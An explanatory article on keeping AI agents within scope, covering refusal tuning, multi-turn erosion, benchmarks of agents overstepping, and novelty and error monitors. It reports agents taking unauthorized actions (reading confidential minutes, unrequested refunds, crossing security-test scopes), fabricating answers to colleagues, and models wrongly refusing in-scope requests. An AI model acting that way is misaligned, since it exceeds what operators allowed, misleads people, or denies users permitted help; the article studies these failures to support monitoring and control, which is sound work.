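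Letting a model reason before it answers had no consistent effect. Reasoning versions of Qwen-3 scored lower on average, and Lei and colleagues suspect that reasoning helps a model justify accepting a request. With reasoning, the 32-billion-parameter model's score fell from 72 to 34, but the 30-billion-parameter model's rose from 65 to 89, higher than any other open-weight model in the table.

The newest models in the table date from August 2025, and their successors may refuse more reliably. The test also leaves out the hardest ordinary cases, such as a request to refund a toaster bought at another shop. Three people agreed on each of its in-scope questions, and even the reworded questions ask for the answer to an exam question. So the shop would have to test its chosen model on the paired messages it wrote for its filter.

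### How much to write

Longer instructions increased refusals, up to a point. Lei and colleagues divided the system prompts into eight parts and added them one at a time. Llama-3.3 refused 18% of plainly off-topic questions with only the first part, 85% with six parts, and 71% with all eight. It never refused more than 5% of the reworded questions.

Mistral's refusal rate for reworded questions rose from 7% with one part to 84% with six, while its acceptance rate for in-scope questions fell from 91% to 78%. Because the team always added the parts in the same order, the experiment can't separate the effect of length from the effect of their content.

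### Reminding the model of the policy or the question

Lei and colleagues suspected that a user's message weakens the influence of the instructions before it, so they tried adding two kinds of reminder after the message. The policy reminder tells the model to return to its system prompt before answering. The query reminder tells the model to shorten the request as much as possible and respond to the shortened version. For example, a long, friendly message might become "refund a toaster bought elsewhere", which is easier to compare with the rules.

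| Model | Reminder | In-scope wrongly refused | Reworded off-topic refused | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3 (70B) | None | 0.4% | 4.2% | 53.9 |
| | Query | 8.6% | 37.1% | 77.3 |
| | Policy | 1.7% | 85.4% | 95.0 |
| GPT-5 | None | 1.0% | 63.4% | 89.0 |
| | Query | 1.6% | 74.5% | 92.2 |
| | Policy | 1.8% | 73.4% | 91.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | None | 3.3% | 37.3% | 79.9 |
| | Query | 18.1% | 70.6% | 83.6 |
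| | Policy | 43.4% | 93.8% | 71.4 |

The policy reminder made Llama-3.3 perform much better with only a small downside, but it led Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a smaller closed model, to refuse almost half of the questions it should have answered.

The score understates how much that would hurt a shop, because it weights acceptance and refusal equally while most real messages are in scope. If 20 of every 1,000 messages are again off-topic, then at the rates in the table, Flash-Lite would refuse about 426 of the 980 acceptable messages with the policy reminder, compared with about 33 without it. Even if all 20 off-topic messages were as hard as the reworded questions, the model would refuse only about 11 more of them with the reminder.

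The effect on wrongful refusals also depends on the language. With the policy reminder, Mistral accepted slightly more in-scope questions in English, but its acceptance rate for them fell from 75% to 30% in Chinese and from 67% to 19% in Hindi. A shop that serves customers in several languages needs to measure wrongful refusals in each.

### When the conversation moves

A customer may start by asking about a late lamp delivery, then ask whether the lamp needs an earthed socket, then how to wire one. The first message is in scope, but the last is an out-of-scope request for electrical advice. A check on the first message alone would accept the whole conversation.

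Earlier turns can also make a model less likely to refuse later out-of-scope requests. Lei and colleagues tested this with a human resources assistant by asking an off-topic question right after a reworded one that the model had previously answered. Llama-3.3's refusal rate fell from 99.6% to 53% on plainly off-topic questions, and from 69% to 3% on reworded ones. Gemma-3, an open model from Google, still refused nearly all the plain questions, but its refusal rate on reworded ones fell from 74% to 23%. In another test, asking several ordinary in-scope questions first slightly lowered most models' refusal rates, although Qwen-3's hardly changed.

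This is a reason to check each message separately as well as in context. After the agent declines or mistakenly answers an off-topic request, removing that exchange from the context may also help, though Lei and colleagues did not test that.

Users can widen a task without appearing to make a new request. *AppSci-Bench* (2026) includes cases in which a user adds a requirement as a casual aside, as if it were obviously part of the job. Agents passed if they pointed out the trade-off with the original task and revised their plan openly. They passed two cases and failed three, typically by doing the extra work competently without mentioning the trade-off. Agents resisted open pushback more often, passing five of seven cases. These are very few cases, but the difference is plausible because an agent can more easily tell that something is in dispute when the user argues.

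### Questions that arrive in the middle of a task

Requests can also come from someone other than the customer. Suppose the shop agent writes to the delivery company's support desk about a missing parcel, and the desk asks whether the customer has checked with the neighbours. The agent doesn't know and should ask the customer, but it may answer yes anyway.

In *MIRAGE-Bench*, Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2025) built a test from situations like one they had noticed, in which an agent asked a simulated chief technology officer to approve taking some code repositories offline for an inspection. She asked how long the inspection would last, and the agent made up an answer, "1-2 weeks". *MIRAGE-Bench* calls such questions out-of-scope queries, although the problem is that the agent lacks the information, not that the operator wants it to decline the topic.

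To produce more cases, the researchers ran agents on simulated office tasks and found the steps where an agent had just messaged a colleague. A language model then wrote replies in which the colleague asked a related question that the agent couldn't answer. The researchers froze each situation at that point and had different models choose the next action. A model failed if it answered without the necessary information, overlooked the question, or treated the task as finished.

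Among models that completed the whole test, failure rates on these questions ranged from 32% for GPT-4o to 50% for Llama-3.3 and a small Qwen model, with Claude 3.7 Sonnet at 37%. These models are now old, and the figures are approximate because another language model scored the responses and agreed with human labels on only 76% of a sample from the full benchmark. Still, a filter on customers' messages would not have caught any of these failures, because the questions came from a third party after the task had begun.

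### When the agent widens the task itself

An agent can act outside its scope even when the user's request is in scope. Suppose a customer asks where a parcel is. The agent looks up the order and sees a note that two other accounts share the address. It opens those accounts in case they help, then issues a refund the customer didn't request.

In *Authorization Drift in LLM Agents*, Cao, Zeng and colleagues (2026) call this authorization drift. It happens within one run, whereas "drift" for a detector usually means gradual change after deployment. They created 648 tasks in areas such as finance, cloud computing and personal productivity. The agent could finish each task with permitted actions, but each also included tempting extra actions that it was not authorized to take. In one example, the agent has to summarize a quarterly financial report for the marketing team. One model does only that,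 while another also reads confidential board minutes and puts next quarter's budget plans in the email.

The researchers listed the unauthorized tool calls for each task in advance and counted a run as drifting if the agent made any of them. They tested 13 models in 25,207 runs. Claude Sonnet 4.6 completed the task in 92% of runs but drifted in 57%, and it completed the task without drifting in only 40%. Qwen3.5, with 397 billion parameters, also completed 92% and drifted in 43%. Llama 4 Maverick drifted in 3% of runs but completed only 27%, so it may have drifted less because it did less.

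Overstepping was avoidable on most tasks. Eight models made up to 32 runs per task, and 86% of tasks had at least one run that succeeded without an unauthorized call. However, these rates don't estimate how often agents overstep in ordinary use. The researchers designed the tasks to be tempting, and their automatic check accepted a task only if at least two of eight trial runs overstepped. A person who audited 20 of the tasks also found problems with the permitted route in six of them.

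None of the audited instructions explicitly prohibited anything, so the agents had to infer the limits from professional norms. Written limits might help, but *ScopeBench* (Caldwell, Harley and colleagues, 2026) found that models often cross those too. It tested eight models on 30 security-testing tasks with a written scope. The goal of each task could be reached only by going outside the scope, so the right response was to stop short of the goal. The models crossed the boundary in an estimated 13% to 66% of runs, depending on the model. The estimate for Claude Opus 4.8 was 30%, less than half that of Claude Sonnet 4.6, although Opus was better at the tasks when no limits applied.

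These figures are probably too high for everyday work, where an agent can usually finish a task without breaking a rule. The language model that judged many of the runs also flagged some that had stayed in scope. Stating the limits in a formal document with headed sections, rather than in a casual message, made no consistent difference. Caldwell and colleagues conclude that operators should state the scope clearly but also restrict what the agent can technically do and monitor its actions.

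Cao and colleagues found that agents tended to gather unauthorized data in the first half of a run, and to extend the task or carry on too long in the second half. They suggest limiting data gathering early in a run and checking later whether the task is already complete. More elaborate agent software was not a good substitute for these controls. When one Qwen model had to write a plan before carrying it out, it overstepped in 8% of runs instead of 61%, but the share of its compliant runs that completed the task fell from 94% to 23%.

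The shop could restrict the order-lookup tool to the account of the customer in the conversation, so the agent could not reach the other two accounts regardless of the model's output. The software could also check that the customer has asked for a refund before the agent issues one.

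## Measuring how unfamiliar a text is to a language model

Unlike a scope filter, which requires someone to decide what the agent should decline, a novelty score requires only a reference set, so it can flag kinds of request that nobody anticipated.

The scores an operator can compute depend on its access to a model. An operator that rents a model through an API can use the text it sends and receives. Some providers also return the probabilities of tokens, the words and word pieces that a language model reads and writes. An operator that runs an open-weight model itself can also read the model's internal states, the numbers that each layer of the network computes for each token.

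### With only the text

An operator with only the text can turn messages into embeddings using a separate, small model. The nearest-neighbour method embeds every reference message once and scales each embedding to length 1. It then does the same with a new message and finds the distance from the new embedding z to the k-th closest reference embedding z_k:

score(x) = ‖z − z_k‖.

Measuring the distance to, for example, the tenth-closest reference message instead of the closest keeps one odd reference message from making similar ones look normal. The method assumes nothing about how the reference messages are distributed, but like other embedding comparisons, it fails when a message uses familiar words for an out-of-scope purpose.

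Mahalanobis distance is measured from the mean of the reference set, and it takes into account how much the reference texts vary in each direction. Let μ be the mean and Σ the covariance matrix, which records how the dimensions of the embeddings vary separately and together. The squared distance is

score(x) = (z − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ).

Suppose embeddings have two uncorrelated dimensions with mean (0, 0) and variances 4 and 0.25. The points (2, 0) and (0, 2) are both at a Euclidean distance of 2 from the mean. Their squared Mahalanobis distances are 2²/4 = 1 and 2²/0.25 = 16, so the first point is one standard deviation from the mean, which is common, and the second is four. If the operator has sorted its reference texts into types, it can compute a mean for each type and use the Mahalanobis distance to the nearest one.

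This adjustment can make a large difference. When Ganguly and colleagues compared 10,000 safe texts with 2,000 toxic ones, ordinary distance from the mean gave an AUROC of 0.73 and Mahalanobis distance gave 0.94. However, estimating the covariance matrix takes a lot of data. For embeddings with 1,024 dimensions, the matrix has more than 500,000 separate entries. If there are fewer reference messages than dimensions, it has no inverse and the formula needs a correction.

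### Trust The Typical

Ganguly and colleagues' method, T3, also needs only text embeddings, which it takes from three different models. For each model, T3 draws a ball around every reference prompt, just large enough to reach that prompt's k nearest neighbours in the reference set. It records whether a new prompt falls inside any of these balls, and how many. T3 also draws a ball around the new prompt, just large enough to reach its k nearest neighbours among the other prompts under test. It records whether this ball contains any reference prompts, and what share of the reference set it contains.

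The three models therefore produce twelve numbers for each prompt. T3 learns the usual pattern of these numbers from normal prompts and gives higher scores to prompts whose numbers depart from it. One version describes the pattern with a mixture of bell-shaped distributions, and another uses a one-class support vector machine, which draws a boundary around normal examples. Half of the twelve numbers depend on the other prompts under test, so a shop that checks messages one at a time would have to keep recent messages for comparison.

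On six collections of toxic or hateful text, the one-class version flagged 2% to 19% of normal prompts when it caught 95% of the harmful texts. Google's Perspective API, a commercial toxicity detector, flagged 11% to 52%. DuoGuard, a safety model trained on harmful examples, flagged 62% to 91%. T3 also worked on text in other languages when its reference set was in English, with an AUROC near 0.98 across 14 languages on one benchmark.

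But the normal and harmful texts also differed in style. The normal texts were instructions to an assistant, while much of the harmful text came from social media and comment sections. A detector could therefore separate tweets from instructions without responding to the offensive content. Including harmless tweets among the normal texts would have tested this, but all the normal texts came from the instruction collections.

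T3 did much worse when the harmful texts also looked like ordinary questions to an assistant. On two such collections, BeaverTails and XSTest, the one-class version had AUROCs of 0.61 and 0.58 and flagged 88% of normal prompts at the same setting. DuoGuard's AUROCs were 0.85 and 0.84. T3 did well on AdvBench, a set of direct instructions to do harm, with an AUROC of 0.96. This suggests that meaning matters too, although the AdvBench prompts also share a distinctive, terse wording. Style probably explains a substantial part of the best results.

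Some comparisons with older OOD methods are also hard to interpret. One of these methods had an AUROC of 0.11 on a collection of offensive tweets. Reversing its score would give 0.89, so the score was informative but ranked texts in the wrong order.

A detector that reacts to style would flag the slangy message to the shop about the birthday parcel. Using real customer messages as the reference set should reduce this problem. T3 doesn't need many, since its AUROC reached about 0.90 with 1,000 reference prompts. But its published tests concern harmful content and don't show how well it can enforce a scope as narrow as the shop's.

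### With token probabilities

Many scores based on probabilities were designed for classifiers, which choose among a fixed set of labels. *From Out-of-Distribution Detection to Hallucination Detection* (Liu, Pourreza and colleagues, 2026) adapts such scores to language models by treating next-token prediction as classification, with one label per token. The paper uses the scores to find wrong answers in reasoning tasks.

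The simplest score uses the maximum softmax probability. Softmax is the function that turns a network's raw output scores into probabilities that add up to 1. The method takes the largest probability and subtracts it from 1:

score(x) = 1 − max p(y | x), over all labels y.

Energy uses the raw scores f_y(x) directly:

score(x) = −log Σ exp(f_y(x)), summed over all labels y.

Suppose an intent classifier with three request types gives one message the raw scores 5, 1 and 0, and another message 2, −2 and −3. The highest probability is 0.98 for both, because softmax depends only on the differences between the scores. Energy also depends on how large the scores are. It is about −5.0 for the first message and −2.0 for the second, and the higher energy marks the second as less familiar. Both the highest probability and the energy fail as measures when the classifier gives a high raw score to a message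 that belongs to none of its types.

Perplexity measures how hard it is for a language model to predict a text. The model reads the text from the start and gives a probability to each token in light of the tokens before it. For a text of T tokens,

perplexity(x) = exp(−(1/T) Σ log p(x_t | x_1, …, x_{t−1})).

If a model gives the three tokens of a text probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, the text's perplexity is 4, the same as if each token had a probability of 1/4.

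Perplexity can be high for normal text that is hard to predict, such as the shop's order codes, and low for out-of-scope text that is easy to predict, such as a plainly worded request for an essay. *Fine-Tuning Deteriorates General Textual Out-of-Distribution Detection by Distorting Task-Agnostic Features* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2023) tested perplexity with a small GPT-2 model fine-tuned on normal texts. At a threshold that accepted 95% of normal texts, perplexity missed 93% of unfamiliar texts that had a similar style but belonged to new categories, compared with 95% for flagging texts at random.

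### Why raw likelihood misleads

The likelihood of a text is the product of its token probabilities. Each extra token multiplies the product by a number no greater than 1, so long texts tend to have low likelihoods whatever they are about. *Your Finetuned Large Language Model is Already a Powerful Out-of-distribution Detector* (Zhang, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) reports an extreme case with Llama 2, in which the normal texts were long newsgroup posts and the unfamiliar texts were short sentences from film reviews. Raw likelihood had an AUROC of 0.008, so almost every review sentence was rated more familiar than almost every newsgroup post.

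Perplexity corrects for length by averaging over tokens, but some wording is also easier to predict than other wording, whatever the topic. A likelihood ratio corrects for both by comparing two versions of the same model. One is the base model, and the other is a copy fine-tuned on normal texts:

score(x) = p_base(x) / p_tuned(x).

A text's length and general predictability affect both likelihoods in much the same way, so their effects largely cancel out. The remaining difference comes mostly from fine-tuning, which raises the likelihood of texts similar to the normal ones.

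Suppose the shop fine-tunes a model on past customer messages. A long complaint about a late parcel has a log-likelihood of −85 under the base model and −60 under the fine-tuned one. The request for an essay has log-likelihoods of −22 and −27. Under the fine-tuned model alone, the complaint looks less familiar, since −60 is lower than −27. The log of the likelihood ratio, which is the base value minus the fine-tuned value, is −25 for the complaint and +5 for the essay request, so the ratio correctly ranks the essay request as less familiar.

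The Neyman–Pearson lemma also supports using a ratio. If the operator knew how likely a text was under both the in-scope and the out-of-scope distribution, the ratio of the two likelihoods would give the fewest misses at any chosen false alarm rate. Nobody knows the out-of-scope distribution, so Zhang and colleagues use the base model as a stand-in, assuming that out-of-scope texts are ordinary human language.

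Using the ratio raised the AUROC from 0.008 to 1.000 on the film-review sentences and from 0.82 to 0.92 on the near OOD test with CLINC150. An older method that also used the intent labels of the training queries reached 0.98 on that test. Labels may help more there because CLINC150 has many intents to tell apart.

The ratio can do worse than raw likelihood when the assumption about ordinary language is false. Senders of spam text messages often misspell words on purpose to evade filters. With no spam used for training, raw likelihood had an AUROC of 0.96 on a collection of such messages, and the ratio had 0.87.

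Short questions are also difficult because they contain few tokens to compare. Zhang and colleagues therefore had the fine-tuned model write an answer and computed a ratio for that too. When asked whether the United States has nuclear power plants, a model fine-tuned on mathematics calculated a percentage of states. With the questions alone, the ratio had an AUROC of only 0.13 for distinguishing mathematics problems from a set of yes/no questions like this one. Using the probability of the answer given the question raised the AUROC to 0.75. But for a model fine-tuned on legal text, the best score used the answer without the question, so an operator would have to test which version works for its own model.

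The shop would need to run both versions of the model and get probabilities for the customer's own words. An API that gives probabilities only for the tokens the model writes is not enough.

### With internal states

An operator who can access the internal states of the agent's model can use them to compute nearest-neighbour and Mahalanobis distances, without a separate model. Li and colleagues compared Mahalanobis distance with the probability-based scores on a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model. The table shows the AUROC results.

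| Normal texts | Out-of-scope texts | Mahalanobis | Maximum softmax | Energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film-review sentences | Texts from unrelated tasks | 0.999 | 0.64 | 0.56 |
| Travel requests | Banking requests | 0.86 | 0.91 | 0.92 |
| 38 kinds of banking request | 39 other kinds | 0.67 | 0.47 | 0.42 |

Mahalanobis distance was almost perfect on far OOD texts, but none of the three scores worked well on the fine distinctions between banking requests. In another test, which used a different layer and a threshold that rejected roughly 5% of normal requests, Mahalanobis distance caught only 18% of the out-of-scope banking requests. The same kind of detector rejected every reworded in-scope request. A language model wrote those rewordings, so the detector may have been reacting partly to machine-written style.

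Distances also fail when texts with different meanings produce similar internal states. In Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), *Embedding Trajectory for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Mathematical Reasoning*, answers from different areas of mathematics overlapped heavily because they consisted of the same digits and symbols. Their alternative computes the Mahalanobis distance f_l at each layer l and averages the change from one layer to the next:

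score(x) = (1/L) Σ |f_l − f_{l−1}|, over L layers.

In a Llama 2 model trained on arithmetic problems, the internal states settled after about the 20th of 32 layers for familiar problems but kept changing for unfamiliar ones. A shop that scored its agent's tool calls for unfamiliarity could miss out-of-scope requests, because a refund amount looks much the same whether or not the request was in scope.

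### AP-OOD and the problem with averages

A language model produces one internal state per token, and the usual methods average a text's states before measuring distance. *AP-OOD* (Hofmann, Huber and colleagues, 2026) gives a toy example of how averaging can hide the difference between normal and abnormal texts. Every text has two tokens. Their states are near (1, 1) and (−1, −1) in normal texts, and near (−1, 1) and (1, −1) in abnormal ones. Both kinds average to about (0, 0), so no distance between averages can separate them.

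AP-OOD replaces the plain average with a weighted one. It learns a set of vectors called queries, and tokens that match a query get more weight, a technique known as attention pooling. Let z̄_j be the weighted average of a text's tokens for query w_j, and μ_j the weighted average over all the reference texts. The distance is

d² = Σ (w_j · z̄_j − w_j · μ_j)², summed over the queries.

In the toy case, suppose AP-OOD has one query at (1, 1) and the weighting is strong. In a normal text, the token near (1, 1) gets nearly all the weight, so w · z̄ is about 2. This matches the reference texts, so the squared distance is about 0. In an abnormal text, the two tokens are equally far from the query and get equal weight. Their average is still about (0, 0), so w · z̄ is about 0 and the squared distance is about 4. If AP-OOD gives all tokens equal weight and uses as many queries as the states have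 dimensions, it becomes ordinary Mahalanobis distance.

The researchers tested the method on a summarization model fine-tuned on BBC news articles. The table gives the miss rates for detection based on the model's internal states for the input text, at a threshold that accepted 95% of normal texts. Deep SVDD is an older method that learns to place normal texts close to a single point.

| Unfamiliar texts | Nearest neighbours | Mahalanobis | Deep SVDD | AP-OOD |
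|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNN and Daily Mail articles | 99% | 92% | 74% | 13% |
| Articles from 38 news publications | 88% | 64% | 36% | 6% |
| Reddit posts | 51% | 2% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
| Casual dialogues | 3% | 0.2% | 0.7% | 0.0% |

Most methods could detect the dialogues and Reddit posts, but AP-OOD was better at detecting news from other publishers, which resembled the normal texts much more closely.

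The gains were much smaller for a model that translated English into French. On average, AP-OOD missed 75% of unfamiliar texts when it used the input, compared with 80% for the best competing method, and 70% when it used the output, compared with 77%. With input states, AP-OOD missed 22% of texts about information technology but 95% of one collection of news, which is no better than flagging texts at random.

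Perplexity was the strongest competitor on translation outputs but did badly on summaries. Hofmann and colleagues explain that a source sentence has few acceptable translations, so low probabilities suggest that something is wrong. An article has many acceptable summaries, so even a good one can have a low probability. The shop agent's replies are more like summaries, since it can tell a customer about a late parcel in many ways.

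In these experiments, AP-OOD learned its queries from 100,000 normal texts, far more than a small shop is likely to have. The models were also small by current standards, and the researchers leave tests on large language models to future work.

### Following features from layer to layer

Shaheen and Mendelson use sparse autoencoders to follow how a model processes a text. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that rewrites a model's internal state as a combination of a few features out of thousands. Many of these features correspond to recognizable concepts, such as business acquisitions or software updates.

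The method averages each feature over the tokens of a text, separately for each layer, and drops features that are active in too many kinds of text. It then keeps the ten strongest at each layer. From in-scope texts alone, it counts how often feature i at one layer occurs together with feature j at the next. These counts give the probability

p(j | i) = (C(i, j) + α) / (N(i) + αD),

where C(i, j) is the count for the pair, N(i) is the total for all pairs that start with i, and D is the number of features. The small constant α gives unseen pairs a probability above zero. The novelty score is the average of −log p(j | i) over all active pairs and layers, so a text with many rare transitions gets a high score.

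Simple versions of the method worked better when they included transitions between layers. Checking for familiar features at single layers gave an average AUROC of 0.84, while checking for familiar pairs of features at adjacent layers gave 0.92. Extending the check to three layers did not improve the result further. A related detector did much worse when it used the model's raw internal states instead of sparse features.

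In tests on two Gemma 2 models, whether the full feature method or the likelihood ratio did better depended on the data. The likelihood ratio was clearly better when the normal texts were newsgroup posts. At thresholds that caught 95% of long film reviews, it wrongly flagged 0.7% of normal posts on the smaller model and 1.7% on the larger, compared with 62% and 34% for the feature method. The feature method did better when the normal texts were news articles on one topic. On the smaller model, its AUROC ranged from 0.88 to 0.98 depending on the topic, compared with 0.73 to 0.82 for the likelihood ratio.

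The feature method did worst on CLINC150. To catch 95% of out-of-scope queries, it flagged 83% of in-scope queries on the smaller model and 48% on the larger. The likelihood ratio flagged 56% and 64%, which is also far too many for a shop. Shaheen and Mendelson explain that the method's features are coarser than the 150 intents, so in-scope queries produce such varied transitions that an out-of-scope query no longer stands out. They used autoencoders with about 16,000 features. A larger set might draw finer distinctions, but they did not test this.

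The method is attractive partly because an operator can read descriptions of the transitions behind a score, but these descriptions are not always reliable. For an article about Microsoft's messaging software, one of the main transitions was described as going from software updates to electron interactions and superconductivity.

### Does fine-tuning help or harm detection?

Uppaal, Hu and Li (2023), in *Is Fine-tuning Needed?*, found that fine-tuning a model to classify normal texts made texts from other sources harder to detect by distance. Researchers used to fine-tune models this way before measuring distances because they expected it to make unfamiliar texts stand out. The paper's experiments used RoBERTa, a 2019 language model, with newsgroup posts as the normal texts. At a threshold that accepted 95% of these posts, Mahalanobis distance in the untuned model missed none of the texts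 from a dataset of logical inference questions, but it missed 25% of them after the best kind of fine-tuning.

The result reversed when the normal and unfamiliar texts came from the same news dataset but covered different topics. With nearest-neighbour detection, the untuned model missed 85% of the unfamiliar items, while a fine-tuned model missed 47%.

Chen and colleagues, also using RoBERTa, found the same pattern across eight pairs of datasets. The table gives average miss rates for nearest neighbours at a threshold that accepted 95% of normal texts.

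| What differed | Untuned model | Fine-tuned model |
|---|---|---|
| Style or source | 29% | 81% |
| Meaning | 64% | 33% |

In both studies, the effect therefore depends on how the unfamiliar texts differ from the familiar ones. Fine-tuning a classifier makes its internal states for different classes more distinct, which also helps to separate new classes from known ones. But fine-tuning also discards general information that the classification doesn't need. At intervals during fine-tuning, Chen and colleagues tested whether a simple classifier could still determine sentence length and changes in word order from the model's internal states. It became less able to do so, and detection of texts from another source declined at the same time.

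A detector could tell some of the datasets apart by text length alone. One collection of film reviews averaged 230 tokens per text and another averaged 19. A near-perfect result on such a pair may therefore show very little about whether a detector can recognize an unfamiliar topic.

Uppaal and colleagues suggest stopping fine-tuning early as a compromise. Chen and colleagues combined distances from the untuned and fine-tuned models, and their average miss rate was about 8 percentage points lower than that of the best earlier method. The likelihood ratio also uses both an untuned and a fine-tuned model, which may help explain why it can detect far OOD texts even though one of them is fine-tuned.

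Fine-tuning on labelled requests should therefore help the shop with customer messages, where only a change in meaning matters. An untuned model is a better starting point for tracking pages, where style matters too.

### What an operator with only API access can use

The model that scores a message can be different from the one that runs the agent. A shop that rents its agent's model can run a small embedding model on its own hardware. Nearest neighbours is the easiest method to start with. It needs no out-of-scope examples, and staff can look at the past messages closest to a flagged one to help them see why it scored high.

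T3 is worth trying if nearest neighbours raises too many false alarms. The shop should compare both methods on its own messages, including slang and messages in other languages, because the published results for T3 depend heavily on which texts count as normal. If the shop can fine-tune and run a small open-weight model, it could instead use the likelihood ratio, which doesn't require access to the agent's internal states.

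Each of these methods measures either a message's distance from the reference set or its likelihood under the shop's own small model. That score may or may not also predict the agent's mistakes. It can back up the scope filter by catching requests unlike those customers usually send, such as requests for Python code, but it can't replace the filter for out-of-scope requests that resemble ordinary ones, such as the one about the toaster from another shop.

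## Whether an unfamiliar input is one the agent will get wrong

Operators want a novelty score mostly so they can step in before the agent makes a mistake, but an agent can handle an unfamiliar input correctly and can also make mistakes on familiar ones.

| | Agent handles it well | Agent fails |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar | "Where is order 4417?" gets the right answer | "One of my two lamps is cracked, please refund it" gets a refund for both |
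| Unfamiliar | The slangy message about the birthday parcel gets the right answer | On the redesigned tracking page, the agent takes the estimated date for the delivery date |

A perfect novelty detector would flag the bottom row, so it would raise a false alarm on the birthday parcel and miss the double refund. A perfect error predictor would flag the right-hand column, but it couldn't replace the scope filter because it would accept the request for an essay.

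Suppose 20 of every 1,000 messages are unfamiliar, and the agent fails on half of those and on 3% of the other 980. That makes 10 failures on unfamiliar messages and about 29 on familiar ones. A detector that flagged every unfamiliar message and no familiar ones would catch about a quarter of the failures, and the agent would have handled half of the flagged messages correctly.

### The case against common detectors

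*Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* argues that many detectors don't measure novelty reliably. It mainly criticizes detectors that use the features or label probabilities of a classifier trained only on normal classes.

A classifier only has to tell apart the classes it was trained on, so it may never learn what distinguishes them from anything else. Researchers trained a small image network on airplanes, cats and trucks, then showed it dogs. The network was 95% accurate on its three classes, but its features for dogs almost entirely overlapped with those for cats. Mahalanobis distance detected the dogs with an AUROC of 0.537, barely better than chance.

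Even when some features reveal that an input is unfamiliar, a detector built only from normal data can't identify those features. When the researchers used OOD examples to choose the most useful directions in feature space, the AUROC of Mahalanobis distance rose by more than 10 percentage points on average. But directions chosen for one OOD dataset made detection worse on others.

Label probabilities measure how strongly the classifier favours one normal class over the others, not whether the input belongs to any of them. A photograph of several objects can be normal and still get no high probability for any one class, while a network trained on cars and trucks labelled dogs as trucks about as confidently as it labelled real trucks.

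Modelling the normal data directly doesn't solve the problem. In one of the paper's examples, normal values centre on 0 and OOD values on 2, both with a standard deviation of 1. A perfect model of the normal data gives −2 and 2 the same density, so both count as equally unfamiliar. But −2 has about 400 times higher density under the normal distribution than under the OOD distribution, while 2 has about 7 times higher density under the OOD distribution.

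The researchers estimated how much error is unavoidable by training a linear classifier on features of both normal and OOD images. Even with features from a very large network pretrained on internet-scale data, the classifier's AUROC was more than 5 points below perfect on a hard test. Detectors without access to OOD examples did worse. A non-linear classifier might have separated the images better using the same features, so some of that gap may be avoidable.

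### What carries over to language models

The paper's one language test used BART, an older language model, fine-tuned to judge whether one sentence follows from another. At a threshold that accepted 95% of normal sentence pairs, scores based on label probabilities failed to flag 95% to 96% of pairs drawn from image captions and 83% to 88% of pairs from a question-answering dataset. These results are very poor for novelty detection, but the caption pairs pose the same task as the normal ones, so BART may have judged many of them correctly. An operator who cares about mistakes would want the correctly judged pairs accepted.

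The problem with uncertainty carries over to models that write text, since a model can be unsure of the next word simply because several words would fit. The problem of finding the useful features carries over too. Balachandran (2026), in *Decodable but Not Detectable*, fine-tuned RoBERTa on newsgroup posts and left out the group about Mac hardware. Detectors given only posts from the other groups had AUROCs of 0.51 to 0.60 on the Mac posts. A linear classifier trained on both kinds of post reached 0.88, so the model's internal states contained a usable signal.

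The claim about what a model learns applies less well to general language models. They have to predict text of every kind, so their features probably distinguish refunds from French history even if the shop doesn't need them to. Broad pretraining also helps with images. *Equipping Vision Foundation Model with Mixture of Experts for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) reports that broadly pretrained networks beat those trained on one standard photo collection by a large margin. Still, on one hard test in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, a very large pretrained network missed 56% of OOD images, compared with 77% for an ordinary one.

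Another reply is that the operator can choose the reference set to suit its purpose. This choice strongly affects the detector's performance. Balachandran tested a detector on scanned documents, with memos as the unfamiliar class, and got an AUROC of 0.326, worse than chance. The reference set turned out to contain memos. After he removed them and retrained the model, the AUROC rose to 0.911. Similarly, if the shop's past "order questions" include requests to refund goods from other shops, the detector will learn to treat those requests as normal.

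Even with a clean reference set, a detector can respond to differences that don't matter. Suppose half the photographs in a set show dogs of 1,000 breeds and half show cats of 10 breeds. Each dog breed is then 100 times rarer than each cat breed, so a detector that models breeds will rate every dog as less familiar than any cat. A detector for the shop could make the same mistake with questions about products that rarely sell.

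Training a model on examples of unwanted inputs, as with a scope filter, helps mainly with inputs similar to those examples. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, a network learned to recognize keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of "other". It then classified bottles and cans as "other", but often failed to do the same for hamsters and mice.

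### Judging a monitor by the errors it catches

Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022), in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, propose changing the target. They define a model's scope as the set of inputs it gets right:

D_f = {x : f(x) = Ω(x)},

where f(x) is the model's answer and Ω(x) is the correct one. An out-of-model-scope monitor should reject every input outside this set and accept every input inside it, however unusual. "Scope" here has nothing to do with what the operator wants the agent to do.

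This definition avoids arguments about what counts as OOD. One image network in the study was 94% accurate on ordinary photographs and still 80% accurate after the researchers brightened them. A detector that treated all the brightened photographs as OOD would reject four correct answers for every wrong one.

The team tested two networks with 27 OOD datasets and simulated a perfect OOD detector by using the true labels. When the OOD images belonged to new classes, even this detector missed more than 7% of the network's errors in most cases, because the network also made mistakes on normal images. It missed more when the OOD images were altered versions of normal ones. Six real monitors also ranked differently on OOD detection than on error detection, so an operator can't rely on published OOD rankings to choose an error monitor.

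When they took images that the network had misclassified out of a monitor's reference set, the monitor caught 77% of errors instead of 75%, with almost no loss of precision. The shop could easily do the same with conversations that its agent handled badly.

*Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (2026) defines model scope differently, by whether the internal features that the model's prediction depends on are present. This could expose a confident prediction made without those features, but someone must first identify them.

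Dario and colleagues compared three kinds of monitor on a network that locates runways in images from landing aircraft. The first checked the aircraft's position and angle against the operational design domain. The second looked for unusual values of image properties such as brightness, and the third for unusual values inside the network. The network made errors on 20% of the 2,212 test images.

| Monitor | Errors caught | Correct results rejected |
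|---|---|---|
| Operational design domain | 23% | 20% |
| Unusual image | 20% | 19% |
| Unusual values inside the network | 20% | 8% |
| All three | 48% | 39% |

The monitors mostly caught different errors, but their false alarms also added up. On deliberately degraded images, the image monitor caught far more errors than the monitor inside the network, often because it rejected nearly every image. In the thickest simulated fog, the network was still right on 71% of images, but the image monitor rejected 94% of the images the network got right.

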